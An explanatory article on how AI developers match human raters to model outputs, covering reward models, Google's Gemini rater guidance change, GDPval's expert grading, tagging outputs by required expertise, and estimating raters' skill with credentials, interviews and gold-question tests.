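# Assigning human raters to AI outputs so that every output gets a qualified evaluation

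## Why it matters who rates an AI output

Companies that build AI models pay large numbers of people, called raters, to judge what the models produce. Raters read a model's output, such as an answer to a question, a summary or a piece of code, and record how good it is. Developers use these judgements to train later versions of the model and to measure how well the current one works. Many raters work for outsourcing firms or recruiting platforms rather than for the developer. Raters range from generalists to nurses, lawyers and physicists.

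A rating of an AI output is useful only if the rater can judge it, so someone has to decide which rater sees which output. An output may be a single response, a pair of responses to compare, or a longer piece of model work. Matching raters to outputs is easy to neglect because almost anyone can fill in a rating form.

### What raters do and where their judgements go

Some raters both score outputs and write critiques of them. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which is based on leaked documents, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors doing this work under the name Project Lily. They read real ChatGPT conversations with the usernames removed. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor first summarizes what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the chatbot's reply and scores them from one to seven.

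Other raters compare responses. A woman who rated Google's Gemini chatbot told the Guardian that she saw a prompt and two responses, chose the response that better fitted the guidelines, and rated it for any violations. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the full Guardian report of 11 September 2025. She also had to judge whether responses were true and cited accurate sources. Occasionally she had to stump the model, which is close to red-teaming, where a person tries to make a model behave badly to find its faults.

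A single comparison carries little information: this answer over that one. To train on many thousands of them, developers commonly build a reward model, a second model that predicts which response a person would prefer. It gives every response a number, the reward. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the usual formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

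If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the AI model to produce responses with high rewards. The raters are no longer involved at that stage, but training pushes the model towards whatever they tended to prefer, rightly or wrongly, including on prompts that no rater saw.

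The choice of raters can change which answer a reward model prefers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives two answers about a drug dose, one correct and plain, the other wrong and fluent. Pharmacists pick the correct answer 90% of the time, while untrained raters pick the wrong one 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to the pharmacists' choices scores the correct answer about 2.2 points higher. One fitted to the untrained raters' choices scores the wrong answer about 0.85 points higher, and collecting ten times as many ratings from that group would only make this estimate more precise. If the two groups' ratings are combined, the wrong answer scores higher once untrained raters supply more than two-thirds of them.

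In practice, few pairs get enough ratings to determine their rewards separately, and a reward model pools what it learns across similar prompts. The basic problem remains, because averaging cancels errors that raters make independently and in different directions, but not errors they share.

Ratings can also go into an evaluation report, which might give the share of answers that raters judged accurate or how often they preferred the new version of a model to the old one. People use the report to decide what to fix and what to release, but it does not automatically lead to training. If the raters could not tell a good medical answer from a bad one, the figure for medicine is wrong, and readers cannot tell this from the report.

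### The Gemini skipping rule

In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for contractors who rated Gemini for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. Until then, contractors were supposed to skip prompts that required critical expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes the case of a niche cardiology question assigned to someone with no scientific background.

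Google then reversed the rule, and GlobalLogic passed the change on. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. According to Techzine, they could still skip only if the prompt or response was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected in internal correspondence that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

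Google did not answer TechCrunch, but it sent Engadget a statement shortly after Engadget published its own story. Google said that raters do many kinds of tasks across many products, and give feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because contractors were rating only what they understood. The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that tests whether a model's answers accurately reflect the material it is given.

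A person who knows no cardiology can still tell that an answer is badly laid out or ignores half the question, and a developer can sensibly separate that job from fact-checking. OpenAI seems to do this. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that Project Lily's reviewers judge tone and helpfulness and flag only obvious factual mistakes, and infers that at least one other team checks the facts. The statement that ratings do not directly change the algorithms also matters. Taken at face value, it means that GlobalLogic's ratings go into the evaluation report, not into a reward model.

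But the reply doesn't answer the contractor's question of who checks the cardiology in an answer if a rater who lacks that knowledge may not pass it on. The note about missing knowledge could have solved this if it sent the output to a second, better-qualified rater. Neither Engadget nor Techzine reports what happened to an output after a contractor added the note, and the merit of the rule depends almost entirely on that. The benchmark is only a partial substitute, since it tests answers against supplied material, and many medical questions come with none.

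The old rule was not a model of good practice either, judging by the public evidence. Skipping an output improves accuracy only if the output then reaches someone who can judge it, and the contractor assumed that it did. The two outlets also report no measurements of Gemini's accuracy before and after the change, so the case is good evidence of what Google asked of its raters but no evidence that Gemini's answers got worse as a result.

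### Higher-paid raters who still get the wrong outputs

GlobalLogic did have specialists. The Guardian's report, in Casilli's copy, describes two grades of worker: generalist raters, paid from $16 an hour, and "super raters", paid from $21, who included small groups of highly specialised people. Workers who spoke to the paper estimated that the firm began in 2023 with 25 super raters and built the team up to almost 2,000, before layoffs in 2025 reduced the two grades together to about 1,500. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Fortune (2025) quoted a task lead on a super-rater team in a separate story about a labour complaint, which confirms that the grade existed.

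The grade did not match people to questions. One super rater told the Guardian that he got several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle. He had recently had to check the accuracy of one answer in astrophysics and one in mathematics, and had "no knowledge" of either subject. Another worker, a writer by trade, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. That task involved supplying information rather than rating it, but the mismatch was the same. Time limits made the work harder. A third worker's limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each.

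Bloomberg had earlier found, in a passage that OSnews quotes, that Google contractors without specific expertise were assessing answers about medication doses and state laws, sometimes with three minutes for an answer.

The industry's main response has been to hire raters with higher qualifications. Scale AI started with contractors who labelled text and images, then gradually brought in people with doctorates and nursing degrees. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was turning to newer suppliers such as Mercor, a firm that finds experts for AI companies. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists coders, legal experts and investment bankers among those who now grade outputs through such platforms. Hiring experts helps, because a company needs a cardiologist before it can send one a cardiology answer, but it does not ensure that each output reaches the right expert. Workers told the Guardian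 that GlobalLogic had hired people with doctorates in physics, but that an astrophysics question still went to a super rater who knew nothing about the subject.

### What a count of ratings leaves out

An output can miss out on a proper evaluation because nobody rates it, because fewer people rate it than the developer planned, or because the planned number of people rate it but aren't qualified to judge it. A manager who counts completed ratings will notice the first two problems but not the third, because the count is the same whether or not the raters are qualified.

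The main harm of the change to the Gemini rule was that it hid questions no contractor was qualified to rate. When contractors could skip, such a question would have gone unrated in the records, and somebody could have looked for a suitable rater. Once they could not skip, the same question came back with a rating, and unless somebody read the notes, it was counted as if a qualified person had rated it.

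Agreement between raters does not reliably expose the problem. At GlobalLogic, two raters got the same case and met if they disagreed. One worker told the Guardian that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist the Guardian consulted, thought such meetings could improve accuracy but warned that the more motivated or culturally confident person may sway the result. Two raters can also agree without any bullying because both believe the same fluent mistake.

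A completed rating may even involve no judgement. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on projects that can include more than ten thousand people, and found that their employers had dismissed several for letting an AI do the rating or other work. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. Four interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do establish that a completed rating is weak evidence of a considered opinion, even when the rater has the expertise.

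### Raters, outputs and scores as a table

A developer deciding who should rate each output can picture the choice as a table with a row for every rater and a column for every output. Each cell holds an expertise score, a number that estimates how well that rater can judge that output. In the invented example below, scores run from 0 to 1.

| Rater | Cardiology answer | Tenancy-law answer | Python function | Holiday email |
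|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac nurse | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Solicitor | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Programmer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Generalist | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An assignment is a choice of cells in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each output. Each rater has a load limit, the most outputs that person may receive, which caps the number of chosen cells in their row. Each output has a quota, the number of raters it must receive, which fixes the number of chosen cells in its column.

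Suppose both are one, and a rater needs a score of at least 0.6 to judge an output properly. A careless scheduler gives the nurse the email, the solicitor the tenancy question, the programmer the function and the generalist the cardiology answer. All four ratings come back, but the generalist's score for the cardiology answer is only 0.2. Swapping the nurse and the generalist fixes this, and the generalist judges the email just as well as the nurse does.

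These two assignments differ in coverage, the share of outputs that receive their full quota of qualified raters. Coverage is three out of four before the swap and four out of four after it. With larger tables the best choice is harder to see, and it depends on whether one wants the highest sum of scores across all outputs (a total-score assignment) or wants to make the lowest combined rater score for any output as high as possible (a max-min assignment).

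Each score in the table describes one rater's expertise on one output, so an overall grade such as "super rater" cannot replace it. The scores are also only estimates. The example assumed they were correct, but a rater is qualified only if their real ability on that output reaches the standard. If the estimates are too high, a developer can have a table full of high scores and still have an output that nobody has properly judged.

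### The likeness to peer review

Scientific conferences have long faced the same problem when assigning papers to reviewers. Each paper needs several reviews, and each reviewer will accept only so many papers. A score for every pairing, which this literature calls "similarity" or "affinity", estimates how well the reviewer knows the paper's subject. The same failure also occurs when a paper from a small field gets its full set of reviews, all from people who work on something else. Computer scientists have studied the problem closely, and much of the theory of assigning raters comes from them.

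Theorems about assigning reviewers to papers also apply to AI outputs wherever their assumptions hold, because the mathematics is the same whether the item being rated is a paper or a chatbot's reply. Experiments on reviewers, however, measure how particular people behave with particular material, so someone has to repeat them with AI outputs before a developer can rely on the results.

Differences between reviewers and raters are likely because reviewers are known researchers, and organisers can estimate what they know from their publications. A rater may have a degree and a job title but no public record of work in the field.

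There are also fewer papers to review than AI outputs to rate. Even the largest conferences receive thousands or tens of thousands of papers, and organisers can assign a whole batch at once. Ten thousand raters who each finish twenty tasks a day, for example, would produce 200,000 ratings daily, and new outputs keep arriving while raters are still working on earlier ones.

Finally, raters of AI outputs are sometimes easier to check than reviewers of conference papers. Conference organisers can rarely prove that a reviewer was wrong, because there is no verified answer for a paper's merit. Some AI outputs can be verified, such as the answer to a sum or a program that has tests. Developers can mix these items, known as gold questions, into a rater's work to see how well the rater judges them. For a long medical answer or an argument about tenancy law, the only available check may be another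 expert's opinion.

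## Deciding what expertise each output needs

A developer has to work out what expertise an AI output requires before anyone can estimate how well a given rater meets that requirement. Conference organisers have help with this step because submitted papers usually come with an abstract and keywords that indicate what kind of reviewer is needed, but nobody supplies keywords for an AI output.

Suppose a woman in Manchester is having chemotherapy and has missed a lot of work. She asks a chatbot, in Polish, whether her employer can dismiss her, and it replies in Polish about side effects, sick leave and employment law. Most people who read Polish could say whether the reply is clear and kind, but very few could say whether it is correct.

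### Turning outputs into requirements

The developer can describe what this reply needs with five tags:

| Requirement | Tag for the dismissal reply |
|---|---|
| Subject | Employment law; cancer treatment |
| Language | Polish |
| Locality | Great Britain |
| Difficulty | Needs a practising specialist |
| Harm from a wrong rating | High |

Subject tags can be too broad or too narrow. "Law" is too broad, because a patent lawyer may know little about dismissal, while "dismissal during chemotherapy" may be so narrow that no rater matches it. A workable rule is to split a subject wherever people who can judge one part usually can't judge the other. The tags have to cover the response as well as the prompt. If someone asks for a holiday email and the model adds a paragraph on visa rules, the rater needs to know about visas.

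Location matters most in law, tax and public services, where the right answer depends on where the user lives. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a test of AI models on legal and financial questions, covers 114 countries and 47 US jurisdictions in only 1,100 tasks. Users often don't say where they live, in which case the tagger should mark the location as unknown. The rater then has to judge whether the reply warned the user that the law varies by location, which takes a lawyer but not necessarily a local one.

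Rating difficulty depends on the quality of the responses as well as on the question. An amateur can often spot the worse of two replies when one is poor, but may need a specialist's knowledge when both are good and differ in one clause. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare AI models' work with that of human experts, and found that the graders agreed with each other most often about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from an expert's. If a developer never revises its difficulty tags, they will therefore probably become too low as models improve.

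The harm tag records how sure the developer wants to be that the rater is qualified. It is separate from difficulty, since a pharmacist can check a drug dose in a minute, but approving a wrong dose could injure someone. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures in GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The tag has to cover many more outputs than the ones that fail this way, because the developer attaches it before anyone knows whether the answer is wrong.

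Some outputs need a rater with relevant personal experience rather than a particular profession. People who proposed a financial-planning task for LifeVal, OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, were expected to have worked with a financial adviser for several years, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Similarly, someone who has kept a job through chemotherapy may be the best judge of whether the dismissal reply is useful in practice.

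### Hand labels, classifiers and model-written tags

Hand labelling works best when the labeller knows the field. In GDPval, the professionals who wrote the tasks also classified them against O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the work they involve. Someone labelling live chatbot conversations is more likely to be a generalist, who may see the word "chemotherapy", tag the reply as medical and not notice that it involves law. Hand labelling is also slow. At 30 seconds each, 200,000 outputs would take about 1,670 hours, a full day's work for more than 200 people.

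A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each possible tag a probability. It costs little to run and applies the same standard to every output, and the developer can send doubtful cases to a person. But it can assign only the tags it learned, it reproduces the labellers' mistakes, and it tends to do badly on subjects with few examples, which are often the subjects with the fewest qualified raters.

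A developer can instead ask a large language model to read the output and write the tags, with reasons. The model needs no fixed list and can handle a long reply that moves between subjects. Its main weakness is that it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the output. If a chatbot leaves out the tax on a severance payment because it has not learned about that tax, a similar model is unlikely to add a tax tag.

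In OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had models flag tasks that didn't seem to fit their stated occupation, but told the experts to treat the flags as suggestions. They also had GPT-4o label the tasks in O*NET as digital or not, and checked that the results correlated sensibly with an established measure of job content. That check is good evidence that the labels are right on average, but each rater assignment depends on an individual label being right. GDPval didn't compare tagging methods, so a developer would need to do that by having specialists tag a few hundred outputs and counting the tags that each method misses.

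Missing tags do more damage than unnecessary ones. If the dismissal reply gets an unnecessary tax tag, it waits for a tax specialist, who notices the mistake. If it lacks the law tag, the scheduler sends it to a nurse, who counts as qualified, and the records show full coverage.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs need a lawyer. A tagger that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest sends about 93 outputs to lawyers and 5 that need a lawyer to people who cannot judge them. A more inclusive setting that catches 98% but wrongly flags 15% sends about 192 outputs to lawyers and misses only 1. The developer pays for roughly 100 extra readings by lawyers to catch 4 more outputs, which may be worth it for questions about dismissal or drug doses but probably isn't for contract trivia.

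Raters can catch some missing tags if they are allowed to return an output and say what expertise it needs. Google's contractors largely lost this option when the rule on skipping changed. It only works when raters notice that a tag is missing, so the developer should also give specialists a random sample of outputs that aren't tagged for their specialty.

### What the rater's judgement is for

Subject tags suit questions that have a correct answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that developers also ask raters for other things, often without making clear which. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on raters' preferences.) Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters:

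- **Extension.** Raters answer as the system's designers would if they had time to read everything. The designers can overrule them freely.
- **Evidence.** Raters give the designers independent reason to believe something. It may be a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or a community's view, such as whether people find a word offensive.
- **Authority.** Raters help to decide how the system should behave, as members of a public. Their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if they know no more than the designers.

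The dismissal reply raises questions of every kind, and each has different qualified raters:

| Role | Question about the reply | Who is qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does it follow the company's policy on legal advice? | Someone who knows the policy and applies it as the designers would |
| Evidence about a fact | Is its account of the law correct? | A British employment lawyer who reads Polish |
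| Evidence about a community's view | Would most Polish speakers find the tone cold? | A representative group of Polish speakers |
| Authority | Should a chatbot give this kind of personal legal advice at all? | A random or representative panel of the public |

A lawyer is the best person to check whether an output gets the law right, but has no special standing on whether chatbots should give legal advice. Disagreement between raters also means different things for these two kinds of question. When two lawyers disagree about what the law is, at least one is probably wrong, whereas a public panel's 60 to 40 split may accurately record what the public thinks.

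A selection method that works for one role can therefore be wrong for another. Coyne's example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They selected raters using 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off. That makes sense when raters stand in for the researchers, but on a public panel it would exclude people for holding the views they were there to represent.

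Vague instructions cause similar trouble. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own beliefs. Questions such as "Which best fits company policy?" and "Given what you know, is this true?" are clearer and make it easier to see who should answer them.

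The authority role is the hardest to put into practice. The company still chooses the questions and decides how to combine the answers, so one could object that the panel has no real power. Coyne replies that organisations can delegate authority and then stay at arm's length, as governments do with independent agencies. This is possible only if the company accepts decisions it dislikes, and Coyne concedes that designers seldom explicitly agree to that. Without that agreement, the panel is in effect providing evidence about public opinion.

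In practice the roles overlap. If the designers only want the reply to be legally correct, a rater who extends the designers' judgement should also be a good lawyer, and Coyne allows for this case. Panels, however, have to be assigned differently. An expertise score applies to one rater and one output, but a panel is representative only as a group, so the developer has to set its make-up directly, for example by drawing members at random.

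### Outputs that need more than one kind of expertise

Coyne recommends splitting a rating into separate aspects and choosing raters for each. Coyne reports no new experiment but cites work by Hamish Ivison and colleagues (2024) as evidence that ratings of separate aspects outperform overall ones. Splitting also helps when every question is factual but no single field covers them all, as with the law and medicine in the dismissal reply.

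One option is to find a rater with both medical and legal expertise, perhaps an occupational physician who regularly advises on dismissals. This person can follow the reasoning from diagnosis to legal conclusion. But such people are scarce, and most will be stronger in one field than the other.

Another option is to have an employment lawyer rate the legal parts of the output and an oncologist rate the medical parts. Each specialist is easier to find than someone with both skills, and judges their part better than most such people would. But the developer pays for two ratings, and neither specialist is clearly responsible for rating the conclusion.

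A generalist who reads Polish can rate a Polish output for clarity alone. This is cheap, but the developer has to record it as a clarity rating. If the developer records it as an overall rating, a well-organised but incorrect output gets a high score.

A developer can combine ratings of an output's parts when each part stands on its own and the developer has fixed a rule in advance for combining them. Ratings of five unrelated facts in a reply can be combined this way. So can ratings of clarity and accuracy, if the developer has decided that clarity never makes up for a dangerous error. A simple average would break that rule because a high score can offset a low one. On a seven-point scale, a reply that scores 7 for law and 1 for medicine averages 4, the same as a reply that is mediocre at both. Using the lower score as the overall rating avoids this. Scale AI's benchmark gives its criteria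 weights from −10 to +10, so harmful advice can cancel points the reply earned elsewhere.

No such rule helps when each part of an output is correct but the conclusion drawn from them is wrong. Suppose the reply correctly says that the woman's treatment will last six months, that she will feel worst in the first week of each three-week cycle, and that an employer must consider changing a sick employee's hours before dismissing her. It then concludes that she will be unfit for work for six months, so her employer can dismiss her. The oncologist checking the medicine and the lawyer checking the statement of the law both find nothing wrong. A rater has to combine the medical and legal facts to see that she might be able to work two weeks in every three, and that her employer must consider such a change before dismissing her.

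If 90 of 100 replies that involve both law and medicine are right about the law, 90 are right about the medicine, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 81 will pass both specialists. If one in ten of those 81 still has the wrong conclusion, about 8 bad replies will have good ratings from both specialists.

A person with both skills would catch these errors. It is cheaper to have the specialists work in sequence. The oncologist checks the medicine and notes what work the patient could probably do, and the lawyer then uses that note to rate both the law and the conclusion. Because the lawyer depends on the oncologist's note, a developer should compare this method with ratings from people who have both skills before relying on it.

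### How GDPval matched graders to occupations

GDPval is a detailed public example of matching graders to the work they judge. OpenAI built 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Human experts graded 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation.

The task writers needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. OpenAI also required a strong record of promotion and management, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Patwardhan and colleagues give these criteria for the task writers but describe the graders less specifically, as additional experts from the relevant occupation.

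Graders saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For the main results, OpenAI collected three attempts at each task from each model and had three people grade each attempt. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* calls this sort of work prohibitively expensive for anyone without OpenAI's money.

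The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style of the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders may have guessed its source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader with an opinion about AI could have let that opinion affect the ranking.

Human graders agreed 70.8% of the time by OpenAI's measure. A preference for the model's work counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

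agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over all pairs of graders. A tie and a win therefore count as half an agreement. The figure makes no allowance for chance, which matters a good deal here: two people who guessed without ever declaring a tie would agree 50% of the time, and two who chose evenly among the three verdicts would agree about 56%. Seen against that, 70.8% is a moderate level of agreement for experienced people in the same occupation. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings said that GPT-5's work was actually better.

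Some of this disagreement may arise because graders gave one overall verdict on accuracy, structure, style, format and relevance, so two equally expert people could differ because one cared more about layout. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer overall, stood out for the appearance of its outputs and GPT-5 for its accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 14% on plain text but 48% on PowerPoint files. Layout may explain part of that gap, although the plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations. Scale AI, which judges replies against separate criteria, reports 79.6% agreement between two experts. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but narrower questions probably increase agreement.

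OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time and did worse on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts. These limits matter for later GDPval results. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said that the newest models matched or beat people on about 80% of tasks, and described the grader as human or automated, according to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026). *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used AI judges on GDPval tasks and found that three of them agreed with each other 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, but models can agree because they miss the same problems.

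Matching raters to outputs was also easier for GDPval than it is for most developers, because an expert from a known occupation wrote each task and the occupation could serve as the tag. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks as well defined and relatively self-contained, which real requests often aren't. Even so, an occupation such as "lawyer" is a broad tag. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GDPval v2, an internal successor that draws on long projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. Matching may be harder there, because a long project is more likely to need several kinds of expertise.

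### Strict thresholds or graded requirements

GDPval requires its task writers to have at least four years' experience, so an applicant with three years doesn't qualify, however good they are. Thresholds like this are easy to apply and audit, and without one a developer cannot say whether a rater is qualified or calculate coverage. But with a threshold of 0.6, a score of 0.61 passes and a score of 0.59 fails, even though the gap may be smaller than the error in the scores.

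Each added requirement sharply reduces the number of qualified raters. Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 raters, 5% know British employment law, 4% read Polish and 3% know cancer treatment, and that these skills are unrelated. About two people would know the law and read Polish. The expected number with all three skills is 0.06, so almost certainly nobody could rate the whole dismissal reply. Splitting the reply helps, because the developer then needs one Polish-reading lawyer and one Polish-reading clinician. Translating it also helps if raters are judging the law or medicine rather than the tone.

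A graded requirement ranks raters by a weighted sum of their scores on the needed skills. This makes good use of people who are nearly qualified, but a high score on one skill can offset a serious gap in another. With equal weights, a lawyer who scores 0.9 for law and 0.1 for medicine gets 0.5, the same as someone who scores 0.5 on both. An assignment program would treat them as interchangeable, although the lawyer should not be checking the medicine.

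The two approaches work better together. The developer sets a minimum for each skill without which the rating would be worthless, then ranks the people who meet every minimum by weighted score. In symbols, if a rater has score sₖ on skill k, with minimum mₖ and weight wₖ, their expertise score for the output is

Σ wₖsₖ if sₖ ≥ mₖ for every required skill, and 0 otherwise.

Nearly every output needs raters who meet a minimum level of reading ability in its language. The dismissal reply also needs a minimum for knowledge of local law, but a general explanation of what a contract is does not. The harm tag can determine how high the minimums are. A keen home cook is qualified enough to rate a cake recipe, and requiring a pastry chef would waste the chef's time. The minimums for the dismissal reply should hold even when nobody in the pool meets them, so that the reply stays visibly unrated.

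## Measuring raters' expertise before work begins

Once a developer knows that a reply needs an employment lawyer who reads Polish, it has to find out which of its raters qualify. Each rater needs an expertise score in every subject the outputs call for. Before work begins, the developer has no ratings to estimate these scores from, so it has to use credentials, self-reports, interviews, tests and the raters' past work.

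The developer wants to know how often a given person would judge a given kind of output correctly. Only a test with known answers comes close to measuring this, and a test long enough to be reliable is expensive.

### Credentials and self-report

A credential, such as a degree, a licence or ten years in a job, shows that somebody else once judged the person competent. It is easy to check, since many professions keep public registers of their members, and hard to fake if the developer looks it up in the register rather than trusting a CV.

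Credentials, like the tag "law", are usually too broad. A solicitor who has handled house sales for twenty years may remember little employment law. Credentials can also be out of date or come from the wrong country. Even a relevant, recent one shows only that the person can do the job, which is a somewhat different skill from finding the mistake in a fluent answer someone else wrote.

*Better Together* (2025), a study of hiring, found in two experiments that candidates shortlisted with the help of AI-run interviews passed the final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than those shortlisted from résumés. The difference gives some idea of how much a résumé leaves out. The study suggests that interviews may be especially informative in early-career technical hiring, where résumés reveal relatively little. A developer can probably learn more from a consultant oncologist's record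 than from a new graduate's, so credentials deserve more weight in established professions.

Self-report can be far more specific than a credential, because the developer can show raters an actual output and ask whether they could judge it. It works best when the scale describes each level. In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) had researchers rate their expertise on scientific papers from 1 ("I am not qualified to review this paper") to 5 (they had the background to evaluate every aspect). A 2 meant they could review some aspects but not reliably judge the paper as a whole.

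People admit ignorance when nothing depends on their answer. In *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) emailed researchers whose publications resembled a recent AI manuscript and asked how well they knew its subject. Of the 1,055 ratings they kept, 29% were 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, and only 43% were 4 or 5.

Raters looking for paid work have a reason to overstate their expertise, because specialist work can pay more. The recruiting firm Mercor pays a dermatologist up to $250 an hour, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, while a woman who applied for a video-editing job there was offered up to $45. People who know little about a subject may also not realise how much they don't know. A developer can catch some bluffing by asking raters about a few drugs or statutes that don't exist.

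A rater who turns down paid work as too specialised is probably telling the truth, since they lose money by refusing it. A developer can therefore treat the refusal as almost conclusive, and test raters who say they can judge the work.

### Interviews

An interview can show whether an applicant can explain why an answer is wrong, which a licence or a multiple-choice test cannot. Interviews used to be too slow for large pools of raters, but AI has made them practical. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and Mint reports that applicants first have a video interview with an AI. The company asks a small percentage of them to share their screens and show their work.

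It is much less clear what these interviews measure. Bianet reports that AI interviewers on such platforms assess technical depth, but also count "ums" and words per minute, and use cadence and pacing to estimate how logically a candidate thinks. A Polish oncologist interviewing in her third language could lose marks for hesitations unrelated to her ability to check an answer about chemotherapy.

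Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but if interview scores were unrelated to rating skill, the people it accepted would be no better on average than those it rejected. Bianet found people with doctorates and experienced AI raters who had failed to get work and could see no pattern in who got it. Rejected applicants are more likely to complain online than accepted ones, so these accounts are weak evidence that the interviews are arbitrary.

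The 20-point gain in *Better Together* is stronger evidence for AI interviews. But success in that study meant passing another interview, and someone who talks well may pass both and still be a careless rater.

The interview may also be about the wrong job. The woman who applied to Mercor as a video editor told the Journal that she wasn't sure what the work would involve. She ended up captioning clips and rating AI-generated videos, and an interview about editing would have revealed little about how well she could do either.

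A better interview would give the applicant two real outputs and ask which is better and why. The developer should watch the applicant's screen, because the applicant may otherwise take answers from a chatbot, as some contractors have in their paid work. Recording people carries risks, though. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits after a security breach exposed recorded interviews and facial biometrics.

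### How much a few gold questions can show

For AI outputs, a gold question might be a pair of responses, one of which contains a known error. Counting a rater's correct answers is the most direct way to measure rating skill, but a short test gives only a rough estimate.

Suppose a rater gets 7 out of 8 right. The developer wants to know the rater's accuracy, meaning the share of all such questions they would get right in the long run. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test, which statisticians call a uniform prior, the estimate after k right answers out of n is

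estimated accuracy = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

A rater who answers 7 of 8 questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.80. The uncertainty in this estimate is described by a Beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters 8 and 2. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from about 0.52 to 0.97. If each question has two possible answers, the rater could be nearly perfect or barely better than someone guessing at random.

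A test with a pass mark of 7 out of 8 screens out people who click at random but does little to separate mediocre raters from good ones. If the questions have two choices, someone who guesses at random passes only 3.5% of the time. But a rater with a true accuracy of 0.7 passes 26% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 0.8 fails about half the time.

To separate 0.8 from 0.7 reliably, the developer has to choose two error rates. Suppose it wants a 0.7 rater to pass no more than 5% of the time and a 0.8 rater to pass 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of questions is

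n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119

The 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. In practice, the developer would set about 120 questions and a pass mark of 93. If the questions are short factual comparisons, a rater might answer them in an afternoon. At GDPval's pace of more than an hour per comparison, each rater would need at least three working weeks.

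The developer can cut the number of test questions needed by choosing harder ones. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), which analysed data from a crowdsourcing platform, found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on relatively hard tasks, with very little difference on relatively easy ones. Suppose a specialist gets 90% of hard questions right and a generalist gets 60%. With the same error rates, a 14-question test with a pass mark of 12 is enough to tell them apart. On easy questions, where the specialist gets 97% and the generalist 95%, the developer would need about 630 questions.

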